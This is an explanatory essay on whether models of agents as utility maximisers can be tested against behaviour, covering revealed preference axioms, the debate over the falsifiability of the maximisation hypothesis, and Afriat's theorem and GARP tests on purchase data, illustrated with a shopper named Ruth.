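# Can models of agents as utility maximisers be tested against behaviour?

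## What it means to model an agent as a maximiser

Economists, biologists, psychologists and AI researchers often explain behaviour by treating the agent as a maximiser, which has an objective and does whatever best serves that objective within the limits on what it can do. The agent may be a shopper, a foraging bird or a computer program. In economics the objective is usually a ranking of options, and the maximisation hypothesis is the claim that an agent's choices are the best available to it by some fixed ranking. Critics object that some ranking will fit any behaviour, so the hypothesis explains nothing. Whether they are right depends on what the modeller commits to before looking at the behaviour.

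Ruth buys one piece of fruit each morning at a station kiosk. She likes mangoes best, then apples, then pears, then plums. That list is her preference ordering. It has to be complete (for any two fruits, she likes one at least as well as the other) and transitive (if she likes apples at least as well as pears, and pears at least as well as plums, then she likes apples at least as well as plums). A utility function gives each fruit a number, with higher numbers for fruits she prefers, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1. A constraint is whatever limits her options. Ruth has £1 and a mango costs £1.50, so her option set is {apple, pear, plum}, and a maximiser in her position buys the apple. A train leaving in thirty seconds could also limit her options, and so could not knowing about the crate behind the counter.

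### What the numbers mean

Ruth's numbers record only the order of her preferences. Any other numbers that put the fruits in the same order represent her ranking equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. Assigning 100 to the apple, 2 to the pear and 1 to the plum means only that Ruth likes apples more than pears and pears more than plums, not that she likes apples fifty times as much as pears. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity, and that social scientists should make do with comparisons of order.

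Suppose the kiosk also sells sealed bags, each equally likely to hold an apple or a plum, and Ruth must choose between a bag and a pear. Her ranking of the fruits does not determine which she should choose. In the standard model, she compares expected utilities, which are averages of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the apple, pear and plum have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the bag has an expected utility of 2, the same as the pear. With utilities of 100, 2 and 1, the bag's expected utility is 50.5 and she should take the bag. With 10, 9 and 1, it is 5.5 and she should take the pear. All three sets of numbers put the fruits in the same order but imply different choices, so her choices among gambles provide information about the gaps between the utilities. If she is indifferent between a pear and a bag with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a plum,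 then the pear has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the plum is 0 and the apple is 1. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius.

Such numbers exist only if her choices meet further conditions. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* lists four besides completeness and transitivity: monotonicity, decomposability, continuity and substitutability. Continuity guarantees that a break-even chance like the 70% exists. Substitutability means that if Ruth likes apples at least as much as pears, she likes any gamble at least as much when an apple replaces a pear in it and nothing else changes. A modeller who assumes expected utility therefore runs a greater risk of being wrong than one who assumes only an order, because the model rules out more of the ways Ruth could behave.

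### Two conditions that choices can break

Transitivity is the more famous condition, and the usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with the same stamp and 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will pay something for each swap however many she has already made, which a critic need not grant. It also addresses whether such preferences are wise, not whether anyone has them, since an agent can remain exploitable, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) notes.

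Transitivity also seems to fail in some simple cases. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker is therefore indifferent between neighbours, yet she may well prefer the first cup to the last. No ordinary utility function fits her preferences, because indifference between neighbours would require every cup to have the same utility. One repair is to assume that an agent prefers one option to another only when their utilities differ by more than some threshold. This works, but it gives the modeller one more quantity to set.

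The other condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If an agent chooses x when y is available, she does not choose y from another set that contains x. (Where she finds several options equally good, the axiom forbids only choosing y and rejecting x.) The axiom is named after revealed preference, the inference that an agent ranks what she chose at least as high as what she could have had instead.

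The weak axiom does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose Ruth picks the apple from {apple, pear}, the pear from {pear, plum} and the plum from {apple, plum}. No two fruits appear together more than once, so she cannot have broken the axiom, but her choices form a cycle. If she is then offered all three at once, she must break the axiom whichever she takes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) makes the same point about purchases from a budget: a shopper can satisfy the weak axiom by maximising a complete but intransitive preference that no utility function represents. Economists who study purchases therefore mostly test a stronger condition, GARP, which rules out cycles of any length.

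### An apple, then a pear

On Monday the kiosk has apples, pears and plums, all at the same price, and Ruth buys an apple. On Tuesday the plums have gone and she buys a pear. Monday's choice ranks the apple above the pear and Tuesday's ranks them the reverse way, so no utility function over fruits can fit both choices.

The exception is if Ruth likes apples and pears equally, in which case either purchase is a best one. This is a large exception because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises any data, meaning that it makes every observed choice at least as good as any available alternative. For purchases, economists rule this out by assuming that consumers want more rather than less. Suppose that on both days Ruth would have paid a penny extra to get the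 fruit she took.

So she has violated the weak axiom. She may still be a maximiser, because the contradiction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the maximisation hypothesis. These are the extra premises needed to derive a prediction from the hypothesis: her tastes stayed the same overnight, an apple on Tuesday was the same option as an apple on Monday, and she could have had one. Dropping any one of these assumptions after the fact is a post hoc adjustment that rescues the model.

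Perhaps her tastes changed, as people's tastes do. The encyclopedia entry on preferences lists models that trace such changes to habit, imitation and parental influence. But the economist Marek Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that no two choices happen at the same moment. A modeller who lets tastes change freely between choices can therefore never show that one choice is inconsistent with another.

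Or perhaps the apples were not the same option. The kiosk gets its plums with the morning delivery, so when Ruth saw none on Tuesday, she may have assumed the apples were left over from Monday. In that case she turned down an apple she thought was stale, and she had never ranked a stale apple above a pear. Philosophers have collected many similar cases. A polite guest leaves an apple if it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it if there is also an orange. A visitor who would happily stay for tea goes home when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Few people would call either of them inconsistent. From cases like these, Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she follows.

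Hudík tries to make the idea precise by defining two options as the same for a person when they match in every characteristic she pays attention to. This definition easily handles the guest and the apple, and it also handles people who favour whatever option is the default and people who prefer a chocolate bar to a mug until they own the mug. That range is a little worrying, because an observer who sees only choices can always suppose that the chooser attended to whatever would remove the inconsistency. The obvious remedy is to apply the weak axiom only where a change in the menu tells the chooser nothing new about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can pick out those cases without relying on a condition much like the axiom itself. *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, requires any account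 of what people choose between to leave it possible to violate the axioms.

The remaining adjustment is to add a constraint that nobody noticed. Apples went up to £1.20 on Tuesday and Ruth had only her usual pound, so the apple was not in her option set. Her buying the pear is therefore no evidence of how she ranks the two.

Any of these explanations might be true, and each has different consequences. If Ruth has gone off apples, she will buy a pear on Wednesday even with the plums back. If she doubted the apples' freshness, she should go back to buying them once she sees the delivery note. If she was 20p short, a 20p loan should have been enough for her to buy the apples. Her choice on Wednesday can refute the modeller's new model only if the modeller picks an explanation before seeing that choice, for instance on Tuesday night.

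### A utility function for any behaviour

Those adjustments at least take some thought. There is a recipe that takes none. Describe each situation the agent meets in full, including everything that has happened up to that point. Write π(s) for what the agent does in situation s, and give each possible action a in that situation the utility

u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever action an agent takes and less to every other action, the agent perfectly maximises that function whatever it does, even if it only twitches on the floor. The online *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies the same construction to consequences and concludes that every object in the universe maximises something.

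The recipe is correct, but for Ruth it assigns utilities to items like "an apple when there are apples, pears and plums" and "a pear when there are apples and pears", rather than to fruits. No item appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. If the modeller has to assign utilities to fruits, the recipe fails, because the apple would need both a higher and a lower utility than the pear. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) correctly says that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour *if* it applies to whole histories of action. The recipe therefore proves that every behaviour is maximising under some description of the options, but not that this holds for a description chosen beforehand.

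This method also cannot be used for prediction, because one must already know what Ruth will buy on Wednesday to write down her utilities for that day.

### Three complaints

People who call maximising models empty may mean any of several things, and an answer to one is often no answer to another.

People who say the model cannot be tested may mean that it is true by definition. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. If "Ruth prefers the apple" means only that she picks it, then "Ruth picks what she prefers" cannot be false and tells us nothing new. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". The complaint is fair about a single choice but much weaker about two, because Ruth's purchases on Monday and Tuesday conflict even if preference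 is nothing but choice, as long as we assume her tastes last from one day to the next.

They may mean that nobody could refute the model, which is different. A claim can be false even if no observation could show that it is. Suppose preferences are states of mind and Ruth, who has no ranking of fruits in mind, grabs whichever is nearest. Then she does not maximise by a ranking of her own, but no record of her purchases would prove this, because a defender of the model could always redescribe the options and propose a ranking that fits. The economist Lawrence Boland argued that the maximisation hypothesis is in this position, neither a tautology nor testable.

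Or they may mean that the model can fail but hardly ever does. On Monday Ruth has three possible purchases and on Tuesday two, which makes six combinations. With ties excluded and the fruits as the options, two of the six violate the weak axiom, namely apple then pear and pear then apple. Someone buying at random would pass four times out of six. The empirical content of the model, the set of possible observations that it rules out, is a third of the possible combinations. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, make the same kind of calculation for shoppers who divide a budget among goods. In their example with two budgets and two goods, about 82% of all possible pairs of choices are consistent with maximising. With a third good, the figure is about 95%. They prove that it approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows,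 if the number of purchases is fixed and prices keep varying enough from good to good. Passing such a test with hundreds of goods therefore gives almost no support to the hypothesis that a shopper is maximising, even though she could have failed.

For any particular model, then, it helps to ask what the modeller fixed in advance, what would have counted as failure, what happened, and what the modeller adjusted afterwards. In Ruth's case, the modeller assumed that the options are fruits, that her tastes are steady and that she can afford everything on sale. Two of the six combinations would have counted as failure, and she produced one of them. The modeller could then revise the assumptions about her tastes, the description of the apple, or the assumption about how much money she had.

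## Can the claim that everyone maximises something be refuted?

Ruth's modeller could keep calling her a maximiser by revising his assumptions about her tastes, the apples or her money. A critic might look instead for people who plainly do not maximise. Herbert Simon held that people settle for options that are good enough, and Harvey Leibenstein that those who run a firm may want something other than its profit. In *The principles of economics*, Boland (1992) argues that such critics may be right but can never prove it, an argument he first published in 1981.

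### All and some

One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it, because the next one might be black. Finding a black swan proves "there is a black swan", but seeing only white ones doesn't refute it, because there may be a black one nobody has seen. The philosopher John Watkins used the term "all-and-some" for statements that combine both kinds of claim, such as "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it". Nobody can prove this statement, because there may be metals nobody has tried, or refute it, because a metal that hasn't dissolved in any acid in the laboratory might still dissolve in another one.

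Boland thinks the maximisation hypothesis has the same form: for every decision-maker there is something that he or she maximises. Proving it would require examining every possible decision-maker. A critic could refute it by finding one person who maximises nothing, but a defender can reply that she may be maximising something the critic hasn't thought of. The critic cannot check everything she could possibly be maximising.

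Boland calls the hypothesis metaphysical, meaning that economists use it as a starting point for research and have put it beyond question. He does not conclude that it is true. He also distinguishes explaining behaviour from explaining it away. An economist who is already sure that people maximise can explain away any odd behaviour by inferring a more complicated utility function from it. One who wants to explain the behaviour has to state the form of the function in advance, and so risks being wrong.

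Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics, agreed in 1983 that nobody can refute the hypothesis, but for different reasons. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) describes them. One is that the hypothesis does not specify what people maximise. If someone claimed that everybody maximises "glitch", and no one knew what glitch was, nobody could check the claim. Caldwell added that even choices that break the axioms of revealed preference do not refute the hypothesis, because the chooser's tastes or information may have changed between choices.

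### One function for every choice

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, replied that Boland had the logic wrong. Some all-and-some statements are refutable, and the maximisation hypothesis is one of them once somebody spells it out. In consumer theory it becomes "for every consumer there is a continuous function V that represents her preferences". Suppose a consumer ranks apples above pears, pears at least as high as plums, and plums at least as high as apples. Then V would have to satisfy

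V(apple) > V(pear) ≥ V(plum) ≥ V(apple),

and no numbers do. There are infinitely many functions she might be maximising, but nobody needs to go through them one at a time, because her choices rule them all out at once.

Mongin borrows an example from Simon to show why this works for utility functions when it doesn't for acids. The example is the claim that there is a constant k such that y = kx in every observation. Two observations can refute it, even though there are infinitely many candidates for k. If y is 2 when x is 1, and still 2 when x is 2, then k would have to be both 2 and 1. But if the claim is reordered to say that for every observation there is a constant k such that y = kx, it fits practically anything, because each observation gets its own constant.

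Similarly, Ruth's choices can refute the claim that she has a single utility function for all her mornings, but not the claim that she has a new one each morning. Mongin's refutation therefore relies on tastes lasting from one choice to the next, which is one of the assumptions Caldwell thought a defender could drop.

Boland replied that he had been writing about how economists use the hypothesis. He argued that if one function V violates the axioms, a defender can always assert that there is another that does not, and that what matters is whether anyone can defeat this strategy. As stated, this argument can't be quite right, because when choices run in a cycle, no function over the same options fits them. The defender has to redescribe the options or let V vary over time. Mongin's theorems don't rule out either move. Only a prior commitment about what the options are and how long tastes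 should last would do so. Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, rejected both Boland's reading of the hypothesis as an all-and-some statement and Mongin's claim that it is falsifiable.

### A ranking of what?

Dasgupta and colleagues give their own counterexample to Boland. Suppose someone claims that every person brought up outside a clinic breathed, in his first year, some air pollutant that makes everyone exposed to it in infancy completely bald by twenty-five. This is an all-and-some statement about infinitely many people and pollutants. Any such person with a full head of hair at thirty refutes it, because none of the pollutants he breathed can have had that effect. So if the maximisation hypothesis is irrefutable, the reason must be something other than its form.

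A decision-maker has a set X of all the options she could ever face, a collection Y of menus drawn from X, and a choice function C that picks one option from each menu. She therefore makes the same choice whenever she faces the same menu. She counts as a maximiser if some preference ordering of X rationalises C.

The definition does not mention profit, pleasure or glitch, so we can test the hypothesis without knowing what the person is after. Caldwell's point about changing tastes doesn't help the defender either. If Ruth stops liking apples and starts choosing differently from the same menu, she no longer has a choice function, and the hypothesis is false of her.

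To test the hypothesis, an observer picks a person, lists her options and menus, watches her choose and looks for violations of the weak axiom. Boland's account implies that the difficulty comes at the end, when the observer has to show that no ordering fits her choices. Dasgupta and colleagues place it earlier, in the listing of the options. They describe a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know about the weather sees him choose differently from the same menu and concludes that he isn't even a decision-maker. If the options are instead listed as "stew in cold weather", "salad in hot weather" and so on, his choices are consistent.

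Every option has infinitely many features like this, and an observer who only watches people choose in surroundings she doesn't control cannot tell which features they care about. When she finds a violation, the chooser may be failing to maximise, or the observer may have listed the wrong options. She can't try every possible list, because there are infinitely many. She can't confirm the hypothesis either, because choices that look consistent on her list might be inconsistent on the chooser's own. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can falsify or verify the hypothesis by observing choices in such surroundings.

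This is a better argument than Boland's, but it shows less than its conclusion suggests. An observer can refute the claim that some ranking of these particular options fits a person's choices. She can't refute the claim that some list of options, ranked in some way, fits them, because the recipe that fits a utility function to any behaviour always supplies such a list. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by requiring the true list, the one the chooser would accept. But then there may be evidence about the list besides the choices it has to explain, so each redescription can be refuted, even if the claim that some redescription works cannot. The observer can ask the man why he had the salad, or she can turn on the air conditioning. If he still orders salad in a freezing dining room, the temperature was not what mattered, and she needs a new description.

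The three economists concede part of this. An observer who controlled every feature of the surroundings, and knew that she did, could in principle test the hypothesis, though they doubt that such an experiment is possible or even coherent. They also accept that their difficulty is an instance of the Duhem-Quine thesis, which says that every test of a hypothesis also tests its auxiliary assumptions. An astronomer who finds a planet out of place can blame the telescope instead of the theory of gravity, but she can also check the telescope by pointing it at something else. An economist who admits only choices as evidence has fewer ways to check his list of options, partly because he chose that restriction.

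### Which parts of utility theory have content

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, ask which of the theory's claims can be falsified, rather than whether the theory as a whole can be. In their main example, an observer can learn that someone ranks x at least as high as y, or that she does not. A data set is a finite list of such observations, and it may leave some comparisons out. It falsifies a theory if no case the theory allows fits all the observations. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya find a theory's empirical content by weakening the theory until every case it still excludes could produce a finite data set that falsifies it. Two theories with the same empirical content rule out the same data, even if they differ in other ways.

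Their main theorem concerns how to write this content down. Every claim in a theory is open to falsification exactly when the theory is equivalent to a list of prohibitions, each of which forbids a finite combination of observations. Transitivity, for instance, is the prohibition

never: x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and x is *not* at least as good as z.

The proof works because any data set the theory rules out is a finite list of observations, which a single sentence can exclude.

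By this standard, transitivity has content, but the utility function adds none beyond the ranking. Consider a shopper who ranks baskets by the amount of bread and looks at the wine only to break exact ties. If bread and wine come in continuous quantities, no numerical function represents her ranking. But any finite list of her choices could also have come from some utility maximiser, so nobody could discover this by watching her. For a similar reason, continuity can't be tested, as Mongin also points out. For purchases from budgets, Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem implies that economists can assume a good deal more without any added risk of refutation. If a finite set of purchases fits a consumer who always wants a little more of something, it also fits one whose utility function rises with every good and is concave, which means roughly that extra units never add more utility than earlier ones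 did.

How much testable content the theory has depends on what the observer can see and what the theorist has fixed. If the observer can learn that someone ranks x at least as high as y, but never that someone does not, the theory is empty, because universal indifference again fits all the data. Chambers and colleagues treat a person as a committee of "selves" with rival rankings. If the selves vote by majority and their number is unlimited, a result from 1953 shows that they can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs, including cycles. If the number of selves is fixed, along with a rule that compares each pair of options only by how the selves rank that pair, every claim in the theory becomes falsifiable, provided the observer can see both preference and its absence.

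### Preferences, beliefs and choices

Some economists think it is a mistake to ask whether anyone really maximises. In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman argued that what matters is whether people behave *as if* they did. He suggested that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each one were seeking as much sunlight as it could get. Leaves don't seek anything, but the supposition correctly predicts thicker foliage on the sunny side. Hirsch and de Marchi report that Boland sees Friedman as an instrumentalist, someone who values theories as convenient ways to make successful predictions.

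Friedman's defence works well against the complaint that people don't do the calculations, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone maximises *something*. His example of leaves on a tree succeeds because he specified that they lie as if they were maximising sunlight. If he had said only that they lie as if they were maximising something, the claim would fit even a tree with all its leaves on the shady side.

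In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an economics that takes choices as its only evidence. They argued that findings about the brain cannot refute economic models, because the models are not about brains. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, cites them as the best-known defenders of the view that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices. The view is attractive because an economist who observes the choices doesn't have to infer anything hidden behind them.

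Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman reject the definition of preferences as choices. They hold that preferences are states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who infers that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next. Beck adds that a preference defined as a choice cannot explain that choice. Consumer theory mostly avoids the problem of mistaken beliefs like Sam's by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying.

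The assumption is harder to make when the outcome depends on what someone else does. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which one player, here called Ann, chooses a row and the other, Bob, chooses a column. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

When all three rows are available, Ann has no reason to play Bottom, since Middle never gives her a lower payoff. Bob works this out and plays Right, the only column that can still give him anything. Ann expects that and plays Top, which gives her 2. If Middle is removed, the only column that can give Bob anything is Centre, which gives him 10 if Ann plays Bottom. He plays Centre, and Ann's best response is Bottom. She has now chosen Top over Bottom and then Bottom over Top, which violates the weak axiom.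 Yet she wanted the highest payoff both times, and only her beliefs about Bob changed.

Adding beliefs to the model gives a defender of maximisation one more thing to adjust, but it also gives a critic more evidence, because Sam can tell people what she thought was on the spoon. If she refuses a second spoonful, an economist who considers only choices has to either call her inconsistent or describe the first spoonful as "green paste that she took for avocado", which puts beliefs back in the model.

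Donald Davidson, who compared the transitivity of preference to that of length, had a further reason to doubt that rationality is an ordinary hypothesis. To work out what people want from what they do, we need to know what they believe, and to work out what they believe from what they do, we need to know what they want. We can't start unless we assume that their beliefs and wants fit together reasonably well. If we could find no consistency in anything Sam did or said about wasabi, we would begin to doubt that we had understood her long before we concluded that her preferences were wildly incoherent. The argument is persuasive, but it requires only rough coherence. Ruth could prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples and still be intelligible in everything else, so the argument doesn't guarantee that any particular set of choices will fit a utility function. It also doesn't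 show that a given creature has preferences at all.

### Fitting everything

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, thinks critics have confused two claims. The first, that people maximise explicit payoffs, usually money, is refutable, and in his view experiments have refuted it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but real responders often reject small offers, and play varies across cultures. No experiment could refute the second claim, that people maximise utility. Write utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what someone consumes and E is everything about her surroundings. E is never exactly the same twice, so some small change in E can always explain an apparent cycle in her choices of X.

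This is logically much the same as the argument about stew and salad, and the answer is the same. A modeller who lets E include everything can fit any behaviour, so the model can be shown wrong only if E is limited, for instance to the temperature.

Hodgson has another objection, which does not depend on the first. He accepts that science needs some unfalsifiable principles, such as the principle that every event has a cause. But he objects that utility theory applies equally to shoppers, rats and bacteria, and identifies no mechanism in any of them. Saying that a chicken crossed the road "to maximise its utility", for example, does not help explain why it crossed. He also argues that any testable predictions economists get from the theory depend on additional assumptions.

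That is true, but it doesn't follow that the testable predictions come from the additional assumptions alone. Chambers and colleagues show that two claims together can rule out more than they do separately, and that this happens only when at least one of them contains something untestable on its own. In the ultimatum game, for example, "responders choose what they rank highest" does not imply that they will accept a small offer, because they may rank pride above cash. "Responders care only about money" doesn't imply it either, since someone who cares only about money may still choose carelessly. Together the two assumptions do imply it, so the refusals show that at least one of them is false. Economists such as Herbert Gintis responded by giving up the assumption about money and keeping the one about maximising.

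## Testing purchases for consistency with a utility function

Economists who study shopping settle most of these points before they see any data. The options are bundles, which are lists of how much of each good a shopper takes home, and her budget and the prices determine which bundles she can afford. They assume that her tastes stay the same throughout the record and that she would always like a little more of something. That leaves open whether any utility function fits what she bought, which they can check mechanically.

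Suppose Ruth spends £10 a week on rice and lentils, both sold loose by weight. In week 1, rice costs £1 a kilo and lentils cost £2, and she buys 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of lentils. In week 2, rice costs £2 a kilo and lentils cost £1, and she buys 4 kg of rice and 2 kg of lentils. Each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for £8 and kept £2, but she chose not to.

Now suppose she had bought (4, 3) in week 1 and (3, 4) in week 2. She would again have spent £10 each week, but the other bundle would have cost £11. She never chose one bundle when she could have afforded the other, so her purchases don't conflict.

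### From pairs to chains

Write pₜ for the prices in week t, xₜ for the bundle Ruth bought that week, and pₜ·x for what any bundle x would have cost at those prices. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to x if

pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ,

and strictly so if x would have cost less than she spent. The strict version matters because of the change. If x would have left her with £2, she could have bought x and a little more of something, which she would have liked better than x. So she must like xₜ better than x, and the two cannot be tied.

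Samuelson proposed the weak axiom, which compares bundles two at a time, in 1938. He thought it was enough to recover a utility function. It is enough with only two goods, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, but not with three. Suppose Ruth buys a kilo each of two foods every week for three weeks. The table lists each week's prices, in the order rice, lentils, oats, and the cost of each pair of foods, all in pounds. Each week she buys the pair that costs £4.

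| | Rice and oats | Rice and lentils | Lentils and oats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Week 2, prices (3, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Week 3, prices (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No two weeks' choices conflict, but the three together form a cycle. She chose rice and oats over rice and lentils in week 1, rice and lentils over lentils and oats in week 2, and lentils and oats over rice and oats in week 3.

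In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker dealt with this by following chains. One bundle is indirectly revealed preferred to another if a series of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. His strong axiom forbids any chain of different bundles that leads back to its start. It also requires each budget to have a single best bundle, which is more than a maximiser needs, since she may be indifferent between two. GARP allows for ties:

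*if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ.*

The name "generalised axiom of revealed preference" comes from the economist Hal Varian. Sydney Afriat had earlier called an equivalent condition "cyclical consistency" (Polisson and Quah, 2024, *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*).

### Afriat's theorem

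Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what a shopper would buy at every possible combination of prices and income, but real records are finite. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, circulated as a discussion paper in 1964 and published in 1967) uses a finite list of prices and purchases. Afriat's theorem states that some increasing utility function rationalises such a list if and only if the list satisfies GARP.

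One direction is easy. Along a chain of revealed preferences, utility can only stay level or fall, so a chain that returned to its start with a strict step would give a bundle more utility than itself. The surprising direction is that GARP is enough. The link between the two is a set of inequalities. For each week t we look for a number uₜ, the utility of the bundle Ruth bought, and a positive number λₜ, roughly the utility of an extra pound to her that week. They have to satisfy, for every pair of weeks s and t,

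uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The bracket is how much more bundle s would have cost in week t than what she spent. If bundle s would have cost £2 less, it must be worse than the bundle she bought by at least the value of £2.

For Ruth's purchases of (2, 4) and (4, 2), the inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), the brackets are +1 instead of −2, so setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities.

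The numbers also provide a utility function. For any bundle x, work out uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) for every week and take the lowest result. Here that gives

U(rice, lentils) = min(rice + 2 × lentils, 2 × rice + lentils) − 10.

With £10 at week 1's prices, rice + 2 × lentils cannot exceed 10, so no affordable bundle scores above 0, and (4, 3) scores exactly 0. The same check works for week 2.

It remains to show that the numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues start with the bundles that no other purchase beats and give each a utility of 0 and a λ of 1. They then work down the ranking, making each new utility low enough and each new λ high enough to satisfy the inequalities involving the bundles above.

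Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for the utility function. The test has three steps:

1. Work out what every bundle would have cost in every week, and draw an arrow from xₜ to xₛ wherever xₛ would have cost no more than Ruth spent in week t.
2. Wherever arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, add one from A to C, until there are none left to add.
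3. For each arrow from xₜ to xₛ, check whether xₜ would have cost less than she spent in week s. If it would, the record breaks GARP.

In the three-week example, step 1 draws arrows from the first bundle to the second, from the second to the third and from the third to the first. Step 2 adds an arrow from the first to the third. The contradiction appears in step 3, because in week 3 Ruth spent £4 when the first bundle would have cost £3.

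A critic therefore doesn't face the endless search that Boland described. If there is no contradiction, the inequalities give a utility function that fits the purchases. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique (2019) credits the work from Samuelson to Varian with clarifying what the rationality hypothesis means for behaviour.

### What gives the test its content

Without the assumption that more is better, a constant utility function would rationalise even (2, 4) and (4, 2). A weaker assumption is enough, namely that for every bundle there is a slightly different one that she likes better.

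Even so, GARP can fail as a test of utility maximisation when goods come only in whole units. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper has £3 to spend. When a bag of rice is £3 and a bag of lentils is £2, she buys the rice. When the prices swap, she buys the lentils. This violates GARP because she bought the dearer bag each time. But if she cares only about the number of bags, both purchases were among her best options, because £3 never buys more than one bag. The violation would be evidence against utility maximisation only if she could have bought the cheaper bag and spent the remaining pound on something that comes in any quantity, even something the economist has no record of.

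Relative prices must also change for the test to detect a violation. Suppose the prices of rice and lentils double from (1, 2) to (2, 4). If one bundle costs no more than another at the old prices, the same is true at the new ones. The cost at the old prices therefore never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, but a violation would require the last bundle to cost more than the first. This holds however much the shopper spends each week and for any number of weeks. The utility function "rice + 2 × lentils" fits every such record because it makes all bundles that use up a given budget equally good, so even a shopper who chose at random from the budget line would always pass.

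Houtman and Maks (1985) report in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* that studies of total consumption in the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States found hardly any violations. Anthony Koo studied food purchases by 250 households and found that nearly all of them made a few inconsistent choices. National figures may have done so well in early tests partly because, when a country's spending grows faster than its relative prices move, each year's bundle is often beyond the previous years' budgets, so few choices can contradict one another.

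Economists can also use the test to study tastes. In 1981 Steven Landsburg used it to argue that British consumers' tastes had stayed stable from 1900 to 1955. He assumed that consumers maximised utility and tested whether their tastes were stable.

Assuming that the utility function is concave doesn't make the test stricter, because the function built from Afriat's inequalities is always concave. Suppose a shopper's utility is rice² + lentils². Each extra kilo of a food adds more utility than the last, so she spends her whole budget on whichever food is cheaper. A shopper with the concave utility function rice + lentils does the same. If the prices are equal, the first shopper still buys only one food, and the second might too, because she doesn't mind which she buys. The first shopper's purchases therefore can't show that her utility isn't concave.

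*Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) gives a new proof to explain why a finite record of purchases that fits an increasing utility function also fits one that is concave as well. The proof relies on the record being finite and on the freedom to change the utility numbers as long as the ranking stays the same. With infinitely many purchases, GARP still guarantees that an increasing utility function fits, but sometimes no concave one does.

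Purchases can, however, rule out a smooth utility function. If Ruth bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and again at (2, 1), she would satisfy GARP, but any utility function that fit her purchases would need a kink at (4, 3).

### Measuring how badly a record fails

With enough purchases, hardly anyone satisfies GARP exactly, so economists want to know how far off a shopper is. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or efficiency index. Pick a number e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as revealed preferred to x only if

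pₜ·x ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ.

This shrinks every budget, so fewer bundles count as rejected. When e is 1, the test is the original one, and when e is 0, every record passes. The index is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP (or the upper limit of such values, if there is no largest one).

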